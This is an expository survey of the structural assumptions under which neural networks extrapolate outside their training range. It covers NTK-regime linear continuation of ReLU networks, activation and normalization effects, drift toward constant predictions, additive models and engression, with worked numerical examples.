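# Structural assumptions under which neural networks extrapolate beyond their training range

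## What extrapolation means and why it needs an assumption

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters so that the function's outputs match known answers, and the user then applies the function to inputs whose answers are unknown. Most machine learning theory concerns new inputs of the same kind as the training inputs. Extrapolation, by contrast, is prediction on inputs that the training data could not have contained.

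Experimenters in the early 1990s found that plain networks failed to continue even simple polynomials past the range they had seen, but later groups trained networks that operate on graphs and got correct answers on graphs much larger than any in training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to explain this difference in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. They argue that a network extrapolates correctly when something built into its architecture, input features or training method happens to match the problem, which has little to do with the amount of data.

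### Inside and outside the training support

The training support, or training range, is the set of all inputs that the training distribution can produce. Suppose a program generates addition exercises by drawing two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The support is the set of all 10,000 ordered pairs. If the training sample includes 3,000 of them, the other 7,000 are new to the network but still inside the support. The exercise 412 + 9 is outside the support because the program cannot draw 412.

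Xu and colleagues define the extrapolation error of a trained model f as an expected loss over inputs outside the support:

extrapolation error = E[ ℓ( f(x), g(x) ) ], with x drawn from P.

Here g is the true function, ℓ measures how wrong a single answer is (the squared difference, for instance), and P is a distribution over inputs outside the support. The error depends on which P we choose, because a model can have a small error just past the edge of the support and a very large one further out. Computing the error also requires the correct answers, g(x), for inputs that training left out.

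A test input is out-of-support if the training distribution could not have produced it. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated robot arm. During training, all the points the arm must reach lie inside one box in space, and at test time they lie inside a second box elsewhere. An ordinary network predicts good movements for the first box, but its predictions for the second can be arbitrarily poor.

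An out-of-support input is out-of-combination when training covered each of its parts but never the parts together. For example, if every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert and the beaches hold only people and dogs, a camel on a beach is out-of-combination. Such inputs are more hopeful cases for extrapolation than other out-of-support inputs, because the training data include some information about each part.

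Neither term covers a change in frequencies alone. If beach pictures make up a larger share of the test set than of the training set, but the test set has no new kinds of picture, the support is the same. Statisticians have guarantees for this case as long as no input is too much more common in the test set than it was in training.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a rival definition, which counts an input as extrapolation whenever it falls outside the convex hull of the training samples, the smallest convex body that contains them all. In many dimensions, nearly every new input falls outside the hull, so by this definition networks almost always extrapolate. For points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, the number of samples needed to keep a new point inside the hull grows roughly as 2^(d/2)/d, which is already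 about ten trillion for d = 100. Real images also fall outside the hull as the number of dimensions grows. Of the test images in CIFAR, a standard set of small photographs, 92% were inside the hull in 10 randomly chosen dimensions of a trained network's internal representation, but none were in 30 dimensions.

That geometric result is sound, but it means a new photograph from the same camera counts as extrapolation, even though networks handle such photographs well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that position relative to the hull is a poor predictor of whether a model will generalize. The theorems of Xu's and Netanyahu's groups instead concern extrapolation beyond the support of the training distribution, and the new photograph doesn't count as extrapolation in that sense.

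### Two functions that agree until the data stop

Why can't the data settle what happens outside the support? The sine function gives a small example that anyone can check by hand. Its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, the polynomial that matches the sine's value and first nine derivatives at zero, is

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) uses the interval from −π to π as the training range and compares the two functions on either side of its edge. The values below follow from the formula.

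| x | sin x | Degree-9 polynomial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9093 | 0.9093 | 0.00005 |
| π ≈ 3.14 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 4 | −0.757 | −0.662 | 0.095 |
| 5 | −0.959 | 0.090 | 1.05 |
| 6 | −0.279 | 7.029 | 7.31 |
| 3π ≈ 9.42 | 0 | 796 | 796 |

The sine and the polynomial would look identical on a graph of the training range. At x = 6, however, the sine is about −0.28 and the polynomial is about 7.03. A model that had learned the polynomial perfectly, when the true function was the sine, would have a squared error of about 53 there, and its performance on the training range would not have indicated this.

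Any measurement noise makes it harder to tell apart two functions that nearly agree on the training range. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every possible test using data from that range. Let ε be the root-mean-square gap between the functions there, σ the standard deviation of the noise and n the number of samples. For at least one of the two functions, the probability that the test identifies it correctly is at most Φ(√n·ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and its polynomial, with inputs spread evenly over the range, ε is about 0.0015. With noise of 0.1 and a hundred samples, the limit is about 53%, barely better than a coin toss. Raising it to 95% at the same noise level takes some 50,000 samples. Infinitely many other functions stay within any fixed tolerance of the sine on the training range and can behave in any way beyond it.

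There is a caveat. Without noise the two functions are simply different, and exact measurements do identify which one produced the data, as the paper says. Standard selection methods can still get it wrong. The researchers used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data and scores each candidate on the held-back part, to choose between four sets of input features for data from a sine. It chose the periodic features in 81% of 300 trials and a polynomial in nearly all the rest. (Strictly, in all the rest: 37 times degree 7 and 19 times degree 9.)

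Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on noiseless values of the sine between −π and π, where its error was 0.3%. Between π and 3π its error was 156%, measured as the average miss divided by the average size of the true values. A model that always answered zero would score 100%. Measured against the polynomial instead, the network's error was 101%, so it had not switched to that function either. Its output was a smooth curve that eventually levelled off, a shape that came from the network's design rather than from either function.

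When an identical network was given sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, its error beyond π fell to 0.3%. These inputs repeat every 2π, so every point outside the training range has the same features as some point inside it, and the network no longer has to extrapolate. Choosing them assumes that the function is periodic. If the data had come from the polynomial, the same inputs would have led to very poor predictions beyond π. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, extended the polynomial as if it were periodic, continuing the values it was given with something close to a sine wave.

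### The networks, and how training sets them

Most networks studied in the theory of extrapolation are of two kinds. The simpler kind is the ReLU network. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z), which is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The units are arranged in layers, and the network is called feedforward because each layer passes its outputs forward to the next. Much of the literature calls it a multilayer perceptron.

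With a single input x, the graph of one such unit is flat on one side of a breakpoint and sloped on the other. Adding units gives a chain of straight pieces. For instance, max(0, x) and max(0, −x) add up to the absolute value of x. More units allow more breakpoints, and more layers allow more complicated arrangements, but the result is always piecewise linear.

A curve therefore has to be approximated by short straight segments, and the data are needed to place the breakpoints where the segments meet. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Exactness at Inference*, using networks of twelve units that learned x² between −3 and 3. As they raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the number of breakpoints in actual use rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from about 0.40 to 0.05 because the breakpoints were better placed. Outside the training range there are no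 data to place a breakpoint, and past the last breakpoint the final segment continues in a straight line.

The second kind is the graph neural network, or GNN. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads, and a GNN keeps a list of numbers h(u) for every node u. In each round it updates that list from the node's neighbours:

new h(u) = sum over neighbours v of M( h(u), h(v), w(v,u) ).

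M is a small learned network, often a ReLU network, and w(v,u) describes the edge, for example the length of the road. Designers can replace the sum with a maximum or a minimum. A last step, the readout, may combine all the nodes into one answer for the whole graph. Because every node uses the same M, a GNN trained on graphs of 20 towns will run unchanged on a graph of 200, but the accuracy of its answer depends on whether M still behaves correctly on the numbers it receives there.

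Both kinds learn by gradient descent. The parameters start at random values. Each step computes the loss on the training examples, finds which direction of change in each parameter would reduce it, and moves all the parameters slightly in those directions. This is repeated many times. The loss contains only training inputs, so errors outside the support never affect a step. From a given start, gradient descent arrives at a particular function among those that fit the data. It is biased toward some of these functions over others, and this bias also affects the result where there are no data. Predicting how a network extrapolates therefore requires knowing the bias.

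For real networks they are hard to work out, since the parameters interact in complicated ways. The NTK regime is an idealization in which the mathematics becomes tractable. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, and the regime supposes an infinitely wide network, random starting values of a suitable scale, and infinitely small training steps. Under squared loss, training then amounts to regression with a fixed formula. Leaving aside the network's random starting output, its prediction at any x is

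f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs and the data determine the coefficients a₁ to aₙ. The kernel K measures a kind of similarity: K(x, x′) is large when a small change of parameters that raises the output at x also raises it at x′.

This is useful because K does not change during training. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) credits the proof to Jacot and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that as the layers of a feedforward network grow wider, the kernel converges to a limit that depends only on the number of layers. A theorist can therefore evaluate the formula at an x far outside the support. Real networks have finite width, so predictions from theorems in the NTK regime still need experimental support.

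### Labels for easy problems only

The practical question is whether we can trust a system trained on easy problems, for which we have reliable answers, when we use it on harder problems, for which reliable answers are scarce or missing.

Researchers on language models call this kind of success easy-to-hard generalization. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) considers specialist subjects where it is difficult to collect many correct labels for hard questions. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, study the problem using MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. People annotate levels 1 to 3, and the system has to solve levels 4 and 5. In that setting the answers to the hard problems are known, so researchers can check the system's solutions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization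 Across Difficulty Levels*, used such checks to show that generalization across difficulty is often limited.

The problem is harder when there are no known answers to check against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses AI systems that would carry out safety research on other AI systems. We might want such a system to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Nobody can grade that reliably, so we would train the system on a task we can grade, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill transfers. But if nobody can evaluate performance on the real task, nobody can measure the transfer directly either. In the terms above, g(x) is missing, so we cannot compute the extrapolation error.

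Bowkis and colleagues suggest either finding better ways to evaluate the hard task or understanding generalization well enough to predict it. The second approach requires an assumption about how the easy problems constrain the hard ones. Which assumption could apply depends on what changes as the problems get harder, such as the size of the numbers or the number of steps in the solution. Theorists have worked out three families of assumptions in some detail.

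Linear continuation is the assumption that the true function continues in a straight line in each direction from the origin, as a ReLU network's predictions tend to do outside the training range. Algorithmic alignment is the assumption that the network's structure matches the steps of an algorithm that solves the problem, so that each module has only an easy function to learn, and for extrapolation a linear one. Transduction predicts a new case from a known case and the difference between the two. It relies on the assumption that the answer has low-rank structure, meaning that it is a sum of a few terms, each the product of a function of the known case and a function of the difference.

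## Working out what a plain network predicts outside its range

Linear continuation, the simplest of the three assumptions, concerns plain feedforward networks. Xu and colleagues cite early failures on polynomials from two 1992 papers, one by Barnard and Wessels and one by Haley and Soloway. Those papers dealt with example tasks, while Xu and colleagues looked for a general pattern. They found that the predictions of ReLU networks soon approach straight lines outside the training range.

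### Why the predictions straighten out

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues covers a ReLU network with two layers (one layer of hidden units and an output layer), trained with squared loss in the NTK regime. Pick a direction from the origin, written as a vector v of length one, and move outward along it, so that the input at distance t is tv. For any step h > 0,

[ f((t + h)v) − f(tv) ] / h → β(v) as t → ∞.

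The left side is the average slope of the prediction over the step. The limit β(v) is a constant that depends on the training data and the direction. The gap between the slope and its limit shrinks at the rate O(1/t), so it is at most some constant divided by t. Opposite directions can have different slopes, so the theorem is compatible with functions such as the absolute value.

The proof relies on hidden units no longer switching on or off far from the origin. In the NTK regime the units' weights hardly move from their random starting values, and the trained network is a weighted sum of fixed features. Each hidden unit, with weights w and constant b, supplies two kinds of feature, the input x and the number w·x + b, and both are zero when the unit is off. At the input tv the unit receives t(w·v) + b, so it is on when w·v + b/t is positive. As t grows, b/t vanishes and only the sign of w·v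 matters. Far enough out, the features of the units that stay on change linearly with t and the other units contribute nothing, so the network's output is also linear in t.

Along the chosen direction, a unit changes state at most once, at t = −b/(w·v). If the weights and constants start as independent standard normal draws, the share of units that switch beyond distance t is arctan(1/t)/π. That share is 25% at t = 1, about 3% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100, so the switching is nearly over by t = 100.

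The same count gives the rate in the theorem. Between t and t + h, the share of units that switch is proportional to h/(t(t + h)). Each switch changes the features by an amount that grows like t. The effect on the slope is the product of these two quantities divided by h, which is proportional to 1/(t + h) and goes to zero as t grows.

An older and simpler argument also leads to straight lines. A ReLU network of finite size has finitely many linear pieces, so there must be a last one along any direction. But the argument doesn't show where that piece begins. A network could fit its data between −1 and 1 and have its last breakpoint at 1,000, with any number of bends before it. The argument also doesn't apply to an infinitely wide network, which can have infinitely many breakpoints. Theorem 1 relies on the function having been produced by gradient descent, and it limits how much the slope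 can still change at a given distance. Rocha and colleagues point out that the older argument concerns what the architecture can represent, while the theorem concerns what training converges to.

The theorem doesn't show that the network's predictions become linear right at the edge of the data. The constant in O(1/t) depends on the training set and the direction, and nobody has given a general value for it. The evidence that predictions straighten almost immediately comes from experiments.

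The origin also has a special role, because the theorem describes what happens as the input moves outward from it. Suppose all the training inputs lie far from zero, such as temperatures around 300 kelvin, and the test input is near zero. The test input is out-of-support but not far out along any direction. By the count above, half of all units switch within a distance of 1 on either side of the origin, so the function can easily bend there. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, analysed this case by moving the training data infinitely far away along one direction. In that limit, the prediction near the origin is quadratic instead of linear. This is a single-author preprint about an extreme limit, and it doesn't contradict Theorem 1. In practice, it means that shifting the inputs by a constant can change how a network extrapolates. Centring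 them on zero before training largely avoids the problem.

### A parabola continued as a straight line

Suppose a ReLU network has learned x² perfectly between −1 and 1. (No finite network can, but assuming so keeps the arithmetic simple.) At x = 1 the curve has height 1 and slope 2. If the network continues with that slope, its prediction to the right of the training range is 1 + 2(x − 1), or 2x − 1.

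| x | True value x² | Prediction 2x − 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 81 |

The error is exactly (x − 1)², the square of the distance from the edge. It is tiny just past the edge, so a test slightly outside the training range can look reassuring. Training on a wider range does not change this pattern. With data from −3 to 3, the edge slope is 6, the continuation is 6x − 9 and the error is (x − 3)². In both cases, the prediction three units past the edge is off by 9.

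A real network does slightly worse here. Its last piece is a short chord of the curve, less steep than the curve at the edge. If that piece runs from 0.8 to 1, its slope is 1.8 and the prediction at x = 3 is 4.6 instead of 5.

### Measuring the straightness

Xu and colleagues tested the pattern on ordinary finite networks. They trained networks of two or four layers, with 64 to 512 units per layer, on 20,000 examples. The target functions were quadratics, sums of cosines, sums of square roots, and the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the inputs), with one, two or eight inputs. The training data extended to 0.5 or 1 and the test data to 2, 5 or 10.

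To measure straightness, they drew 5,000 random directions for each trained network and took about a hundred predictions along each, from the edge of the training range to a distance of roughly ten times its size beyond that edge. They then fitted a straight line to the predictions and computed R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. They did this for more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. The paper's main text gives R² as always above 0.99, but the appendix gives the more careful figure of more than 96% of results above that level.

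An R² of 0.99 is a slightly looser standard than it sounds, because a straight line fitted to x² itself, sampled in the same way between 1 and 11, already reaches about 0.955, and one fitted to the square root reaches about 0.98. The measurements therefore show that most of the networks were straighter than the functions they had learned, but they would not detect a mild bend near the edge. They still extend the pattern well beyond the theorem, to networks with more layers, modest widths and ordinary training steps.

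As the theorem would suggest, the networks failed to extrapolate the quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, none of which is close to a straight line along most directions. Xu and colleagues had selected each network by its error on held-out data from the training range, as a practitioner would, but this did not prevent the failures.

The L1 norm, by contrast, is exactly proportional to t along any direction from the origin, although it has a kink wherever an input crosses zero. The networks extrapolated it correctly with suitable settings, but the choice of settings mattered more than it did for linear functions. They extrapolated linear functions well across many settings, as long as the training data covered enough directions.

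### Changing the hidden units

The straight line comes from the ReLU unit, which is straight on both sides of its breakpoint. Networks can use many other units, known as activation functions, and each leads to its own kind of continuation.

Tanh and sigmoid units have S-shaped response curves that flatten at both ends. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that a network of such units, with one input and one output, approaches a constant on each side of its training range. If the range ends at b, the network's output at a point x beyond b differs from the right-hand constant by at most C·exp(−κ(x − b)), where C and κ are positive numbers that depend on the trained network. A tanh unit in the first layer receives wx + c. Unless w is zero, this goes to plus or minus infinity as x grows, so the unit's output approaches 1 or −1. Later layers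 then receive nearly constant inputs.

In Dakhmouche and Gorji's informal version of the result, the network reaches its constant as the input approaches the border of the training range. The formal bound is weaker, because κ can be very small. For example, a tanh unit with weight 0.01 is still almost a straight line at x = 30 and flattens out only at a few hundred. A user who knows only that the units are tanh can be sure that the output eventually plateaus, but not at what value or where the plateau starts.

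Rocha and colleagues trained a network of 64 sigmoid units on x² between −3 and 3. Outside that range, its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above 9, the value of x² at the edges of the range. The output kept rising past the edges while some of the units were still changing, and then flattened. These plateaus are wrong, since x² passes 23 before x = 5 and keeps growing, but the predictions stay bounded, unlike those of a ReLU network.

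Levelling off is the right behaviour when the true function levels off. Dakhmouche and Gorji's standard sigmoid network had a mean squared error of 0.0018 when extrapolating the tanh function, compared with 0.218 for a quadratic and 1.172 for a sine. When they combined subnetworks with different numbers of layers, the error fell to 0.082 on the sine but rose to 0.0076 on tanh. The experiments are small, but this is the pattern one would expect if combining subnetworks had changed the network's built-in behaviour outside its training range.

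Many current language models use smoother variants of ReLU, such as GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A single GELU unit grows in a straight line on one side and goes to zero on the other, but Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network usually grows on both sides. Of the 64 units in their network for x², 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, so some units were growing on each side. The far slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, close to the edge slopes of 6 and −6. At x = 200 the network's output was about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. Fourteen of 15 such networks, with widths from 4 to 128, grew without bound on both sides. The other had only positive input weights and went flat on the left.

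If the unit determines the continuation, choosing one that resembles the true function may help the network extrapolate. Xu and colleagues tried this with tanh, cosine and quadratic units, with partial success. Tanh networks extrapolated tanh functions when the training range was wide enough, but did not extrapolate other functions. Cosine networks were so hard to train that they considered only functions of one or two inputs.

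Quadratic units, which square their input, extrapolated quadratic functions in a two-layer network but not in a four-layer one. The two-layer network squares once, so it can only produce polynomials of degree 2, while the four-layer network squares three times and can reach degree 8. Training on data between −1 and 1 does little to remove the unwanted higher powers, because they are small there. A leftover term of 0.001·x⁸ adds at most 0.001 to the prediction in that range. At x = 5, where Xu and colleagues' test range ended, it adds about 391 to the prediction, when the true value is 25.

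Another approach is to have the network multiply intermediate results together. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a survey named after entry-by-entry multiplication, cites a theorem that such polynomial networks can extrapolate to nonlinear functions, even with ReLU units. The quadratic-unit experiment suggests that this ability may not be enough, because the designer also has to choose the right degree, and the training data may not reveal a wrong choice.

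### Layers that keep the output bounded

Most large networks also use layer normalization, which takes the list of numbers that a layer produces, subtracts their average and divides by their spread. Doubling an input that is far from the origin roughly doubles both the numbers and their spread, so the normalized list barely changes.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that for an infinitely wide network without normalization, whatever its number of layers, there is always some training set for which the average prediction over random starting weights grows without limit. With one normalization step anywhere in the network, the average prediction stays below a fixed bound for every input, however distant. The bound depends on the training set and may be far from tight.

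They checked this on networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, trained on a sine, a straight line and a parabola. The plain networks continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the training range, while the normalized ones quickly flattened out, and the position of the normalization made little difference. Flattening out is a drawback on the straight line, which a plain network would have continued correctly.

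This guarantee requires gradient descent. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that some normalized networks have parameters that fit the training data as well as possible but still give unbounded predictions elsewhere.

### Drift toward a constant

Experiments on image and text networks seem at first to contradict linear continuation. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to move toward a constant value. This value is often close to the "optimal constant solution", the best single prediction that can be made without using the input. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, and under squared loss it is the average label.

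Kang and colleagues studied eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks (the classic design for images) and transformers. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, sketches of objects that appeared only as photographs in the training data, and skin images from other countries. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs and recorded its confidence. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant. The comparison using Amazon reviews is weaker than the others because the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that had been misclassified, which could by itself favour low-confidence predictions.

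They also traced the cause inside networks for handwritten digits and small photographs. After training, each layer's weights respond mainly to the few directions that matter for the training data. An unfamiliar image produces internal signals that lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of them. By the last layers, little of the input is left, and the output comes mostly from the constants that the network adds at each layer. When the researchers entirely removed the input's contribution at a late layer, the output was close to the optimal constant solution.

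This can be true of networks whose units would produce straight lines mainly because the inputs change in a different way. In Theorem 1, an input keeps its direction and grows without limit. A rotated digit has about the same overall brightness as an upright one, so its vector of pixel values points in a new direction but has roughly the same length.

In a ReLU network without added constants, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the output by exactly 100, whatever the input's direction. The output can therefore be nearly zero for an unfamiliar image of normal brightness and still grow linearly as we scale the image up. In the theorem's notation, β(v) is small in that direction. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis uses networks of this type and limits inputs to a distance of at most 1 from the origin, so it does not conflict with Theorem 1.

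Rocha and colleagues add that a classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1 and that normalization keeps internal signals bounded. They expect unbounded growth only in networks that predict unrestricted numbers and have no normalization. Normalization cannot fully explain the drift, though, because Kang and colleagues found similar internal trends in networks without it. Rocha and colleagues also cite a proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU classifiers, despite their bounded probabilities, can become arbitrarily confident far from the data as one class's score outgrows the rest.

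The drift also has exceptions at ordinary input sizes. Kang and colleagues slightly altered images of digits to increase the classifier's error as much as possible. The altered images were less like the training data, but they produced larger internal signals and predictions further from the constant. In a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, blurring the image moved the predictions toward the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away, toward higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

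Where the drift does occur, its usefulness depends on what the constant means. Kang and colleagues trained one network to predict the reward for each possible answer to an image from one of ten classes: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The best constant prediction for any class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, which is below the reward for declining, so a network that drifts to its constants declines to answer. This network declined more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never declined, because declining was never the best answer during its training.

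## Checking whether the data fix the right continuation

A plain ReLU network may extrapolate along the wrong line even when the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues prove two results about when it extrapolates correctly. Both apply to a two-layer ReLU network in the NTK regime and a target g(x) = β·x, where x has d coordinates and β is a list of d slopes.

### Covering every direction

Lemma 1 needs only 2d training examples, but they must include d mutually orthogonal vectors and their negatives. With two input dimensions, the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are enough. A network trained on these four points with exact labels outputs β·x everywhere in the plane.

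In a network without bias terms, a unit's output max(0, z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, where only the first term changes sign when x becomes −x. In the NTK regime, the trained function is likewise the sum of a linear function and an even function, which has the same value at x and −x. Since the labels at opposite points are opposite numbers, the even part must be zero at those points. The linear part alone must therefore fit the labels, which determines all d slopes. Training in this regime ends at the fit that needs the smallest change in the parameters, so the even part is zero everywhere.

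Theorem 2 replaces the hand-picked points with training examples drawn from a distribution. The distribution's support must contain a connected region with points in every direction from the origin. Even a small cube with the origin inside it qualifies. Under this condition, the network's prediction converges to β·x as the number of training examples grows.

Ordinary linear regression needs less data than this. Exact labels at (1, 0) and (0, 1) determine a linear function of two inputs. A network needs more data because it can also fit those labels with a nonlinear function.

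Suppose the true function is x₁ + x₂ and every training point has a positive x₁. For any number c, the function

x₁ + x₂ + c·max(0, −x₁)

fits the training data perfectly, because the last term is zero there. A ReLU network can represent all of these functions. At the point (−10, 0) the true value is −10, but c = 1 gives 0 and c = 2 gives 10.

Gradient descent picks one value of c, which need not be zero. For a two-layer network without bias terms and with standard normal starting weights, the NTK formula gives c ≈ 0.71 when the training data fill the whole half-plane. The slope in x₁ on the other side is then about 0.29 instead of 1, and the prediction at (−10, 0) is about −2.9. More data from the same half-plane would not change this.

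Whether the data cover every direction depends on where the origin is. The addition exercises with numbers from 0 to 99 cover only a quarter of the directions in the plane. Subtracting 49.5 from each number and 99 from each answer puts the origin in the middle of the data and keeps the target exactly linear. Whole numbers still leave gaps between directions, which the theorem strictly doesn't allow. Centring can't help with an input that never varies, because the data then contain no information about the target's slope along that input.

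In Xu and colleagues' experiments with finite networks, errors on linear targets were much larger when the researchers held one input constant or kept some inputs negative than when the data covered all directions.

### Sums of separate functions

Few real targets are linear. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, allow nonlinear ones that have the form

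f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

Here each xᵢ is a feature or a group of features, and each fᵢ can be any function. The distribution of each group must stay nearly the same between training and test, but the way the groups combine may change a lot. The features must also have a well-conditioned covariance, which roughly means that no feature is almost a linear combination of the others. Under these conditions, a model of this form that fits the training data also predicts well on the new combinations.

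Suppose a delivery firm charges a fee for a parcel's size plus a fee for its destination. A small parcel costs 5 to Paris and 7 to Rome, and a large one costs 12 to Rome. A large parcel to Paris must then cost 12 − 7 + 5 = 10, even if nobody has sent one. If we had seen only the small parcel to Paris and the large one to Rome, we could raise the fee for large parcels by any amount, lower the fee for Rome by the same amount, and still match both prices, so they would not determine the price of a large parcel to Paris.

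*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) describes Dong and Ma's condition for such discrete features using a graph. The graph has the sizes on one side and the destinations on the other, with a line joining each pair that appears in the data. Extrapolation to new pairs works if the graph is connected. The paper also gives a test for a single new combination, with any number of features. Each combination becomes a list of zeros and ones that marks the value of each feature. The data determine the answer for the new combination if its list is a weighted sum of the lists already seen, with weights that add up to 1. In the parcel example, the weights are 1, −1 and 1.

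When prices are noisy, a longer chain of comparisons gives a less accurate estimate. If each price has an independent error of size σ, the estimate for the large parcel to Paris has an error of about 1.7σ, because it uses three prices. A chain through 25 prices would have an error of 5σ.

For continuous features, the covariance condition limits how far errors can grow. Suppose two Gaussian features have correlation ρ. The model's error is a function of the first plus a function of the second, and these two functions may partly cancel in the training data. *Extreme Eigenvalues of Nonlinear Correlation Matrices with Applications to Additive Models* (2019) shows that for Gaussian features the linear correlations also limit the nonlinear ones, so only part of the error can cancel. The mean squared error on new combinations is therefore at most 2/(1 − |ρ|) times the training error, as long as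 each feature's own distribution stays the same. This factor is 4 for a correlation of 0.5 and 200 for a correlation of 0.99.

When two features have a correlation of 1 in training, the model's error on new combinations of them can be arbitrarily large. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, give the example of two features that are always equal in training. The model can attribute the whole effect to either one, and the data cannot show which is right. Their bound on the error also allows each feature's distribution to change, and the error increases less when the feature that changes most has the simpler effect. In its main form, the bound covers combinations that were rare in training but not those that were absent.

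Additive models therefore help with out-of-combination inputs. They don't help when a single feature leaves its training range, because the training data don't constrain an arbitrary fᵢ there. They also fail if the features interact. If the true function is x₁·x₂ and each training example has one of the inputs at zero, all the labels are zero and so is the additive fit. Dong and Ma call their assumptions stylized, but they point out that without some restriction on the distribution shift, there is no guarantee even for two-layer networks.

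### Noise that reaches past the edge

In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) consider a single feature that goes outside its training range. They measure how hard extrapolation is by the largest possible gap, within a distance δ of the training range, between two functions that agree on that range. For linear functions, the gap is zero. For functions whose slope is at most L in size, it is 2Lδ, because one function can rise at slope L while the other falls at the same rate (such bounds return when testing an assumption without hard answers). For functions known only to be increasing, the gap is infinite.

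An increasing function becomes predictable, however, if the noise enters in the right place. The usual regression model is Y = g(X) + η, where the noise η moves the response up or down. Engression instead assumes that

Y = g(X + η),

so that the noise moves the input before g acts on it. Suppose g(u) = u³, X runs from 0 to 2 and η is spread evenly between −1 and 1. At X = 2 the responses then range from 1 to 27, and 27 is g(3). The training data contain values of g from beyond the range of X. In the usual model the responses at X = 2 would lie between 7 and 9, with no information about g(3).

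We still need to know which input each response came from, and we can work this out from the quantiles. The median response at X = x is g(x), because the median of η is zero. The upper quartile of η is 0.5, so the upper quartile of the response is g(x + 0.5), the median curve shifted left by 0.5. We can see this shift inside the training range, where both curves are known. At the edge, the upper quartile is 15.625, so g(2.5) = 15.625. Other quantiles give the rest of the curve up to 3. The argument requires g to be strictly monotone, because otherwise the quantiles of the noise don't correspond to the quantiles of the response.

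Shen and Meinshausen prove that if the noise is unbounded and g is strictly monotone and twice differentiable, the distribution of Y inside the training range determines its distribution everywhere. In the usual model, under the same conditions, two candidates that agree on the range can be arbitrarily far apart outside it. In practice, unbounded noise helps less than the theorem suggests. With Gaussian noise, only about one in 740 observations at the edge comes from more than three standard deviations beyond it, so a finite sample gives little information beyond a short distance from the edge, though larger noise extends that distance.

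To use this information, a network has to learn the whole distribution of Y, not just its average. Engression gives the network a random input ε along with X and minimizes

E|Y − N(X, ε)| − ½·E|N(X, ε) − N(X, ε′)|,

where N is the network's output and ε′ is a second independent draw. The first term alone would push all the outputs to the median. The second rewards spread, and the total is smallest when the outputs have the same distribution as the data.

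Shen and Meinshausen tried this on air-quality data, predicting nitrogen oxides from hydrocarbon readings. They trained networks of 3 to 9 layers on the lowest quarter of the readings, with ten random starts for each. Ordinary regression and engression did about equally well inside the training range. Outside it, the regression predictions varied widely, especially for deeper networks, while engression stayed accurate for some distance and then drifted moderately.

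If the noise is instead added after g, this advantage disappears. In the quadratic models that Shen and Meinshausen analyse, engression then gives only a linear fit. A target with exact answers, such as addition, has no noise, so it provides no information beyond the training range. *ANGLE* (Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) extends engression to angular responses, such as wind directions, and also requires stronger structural assumptions for extrapolation than for ordinary prediction.

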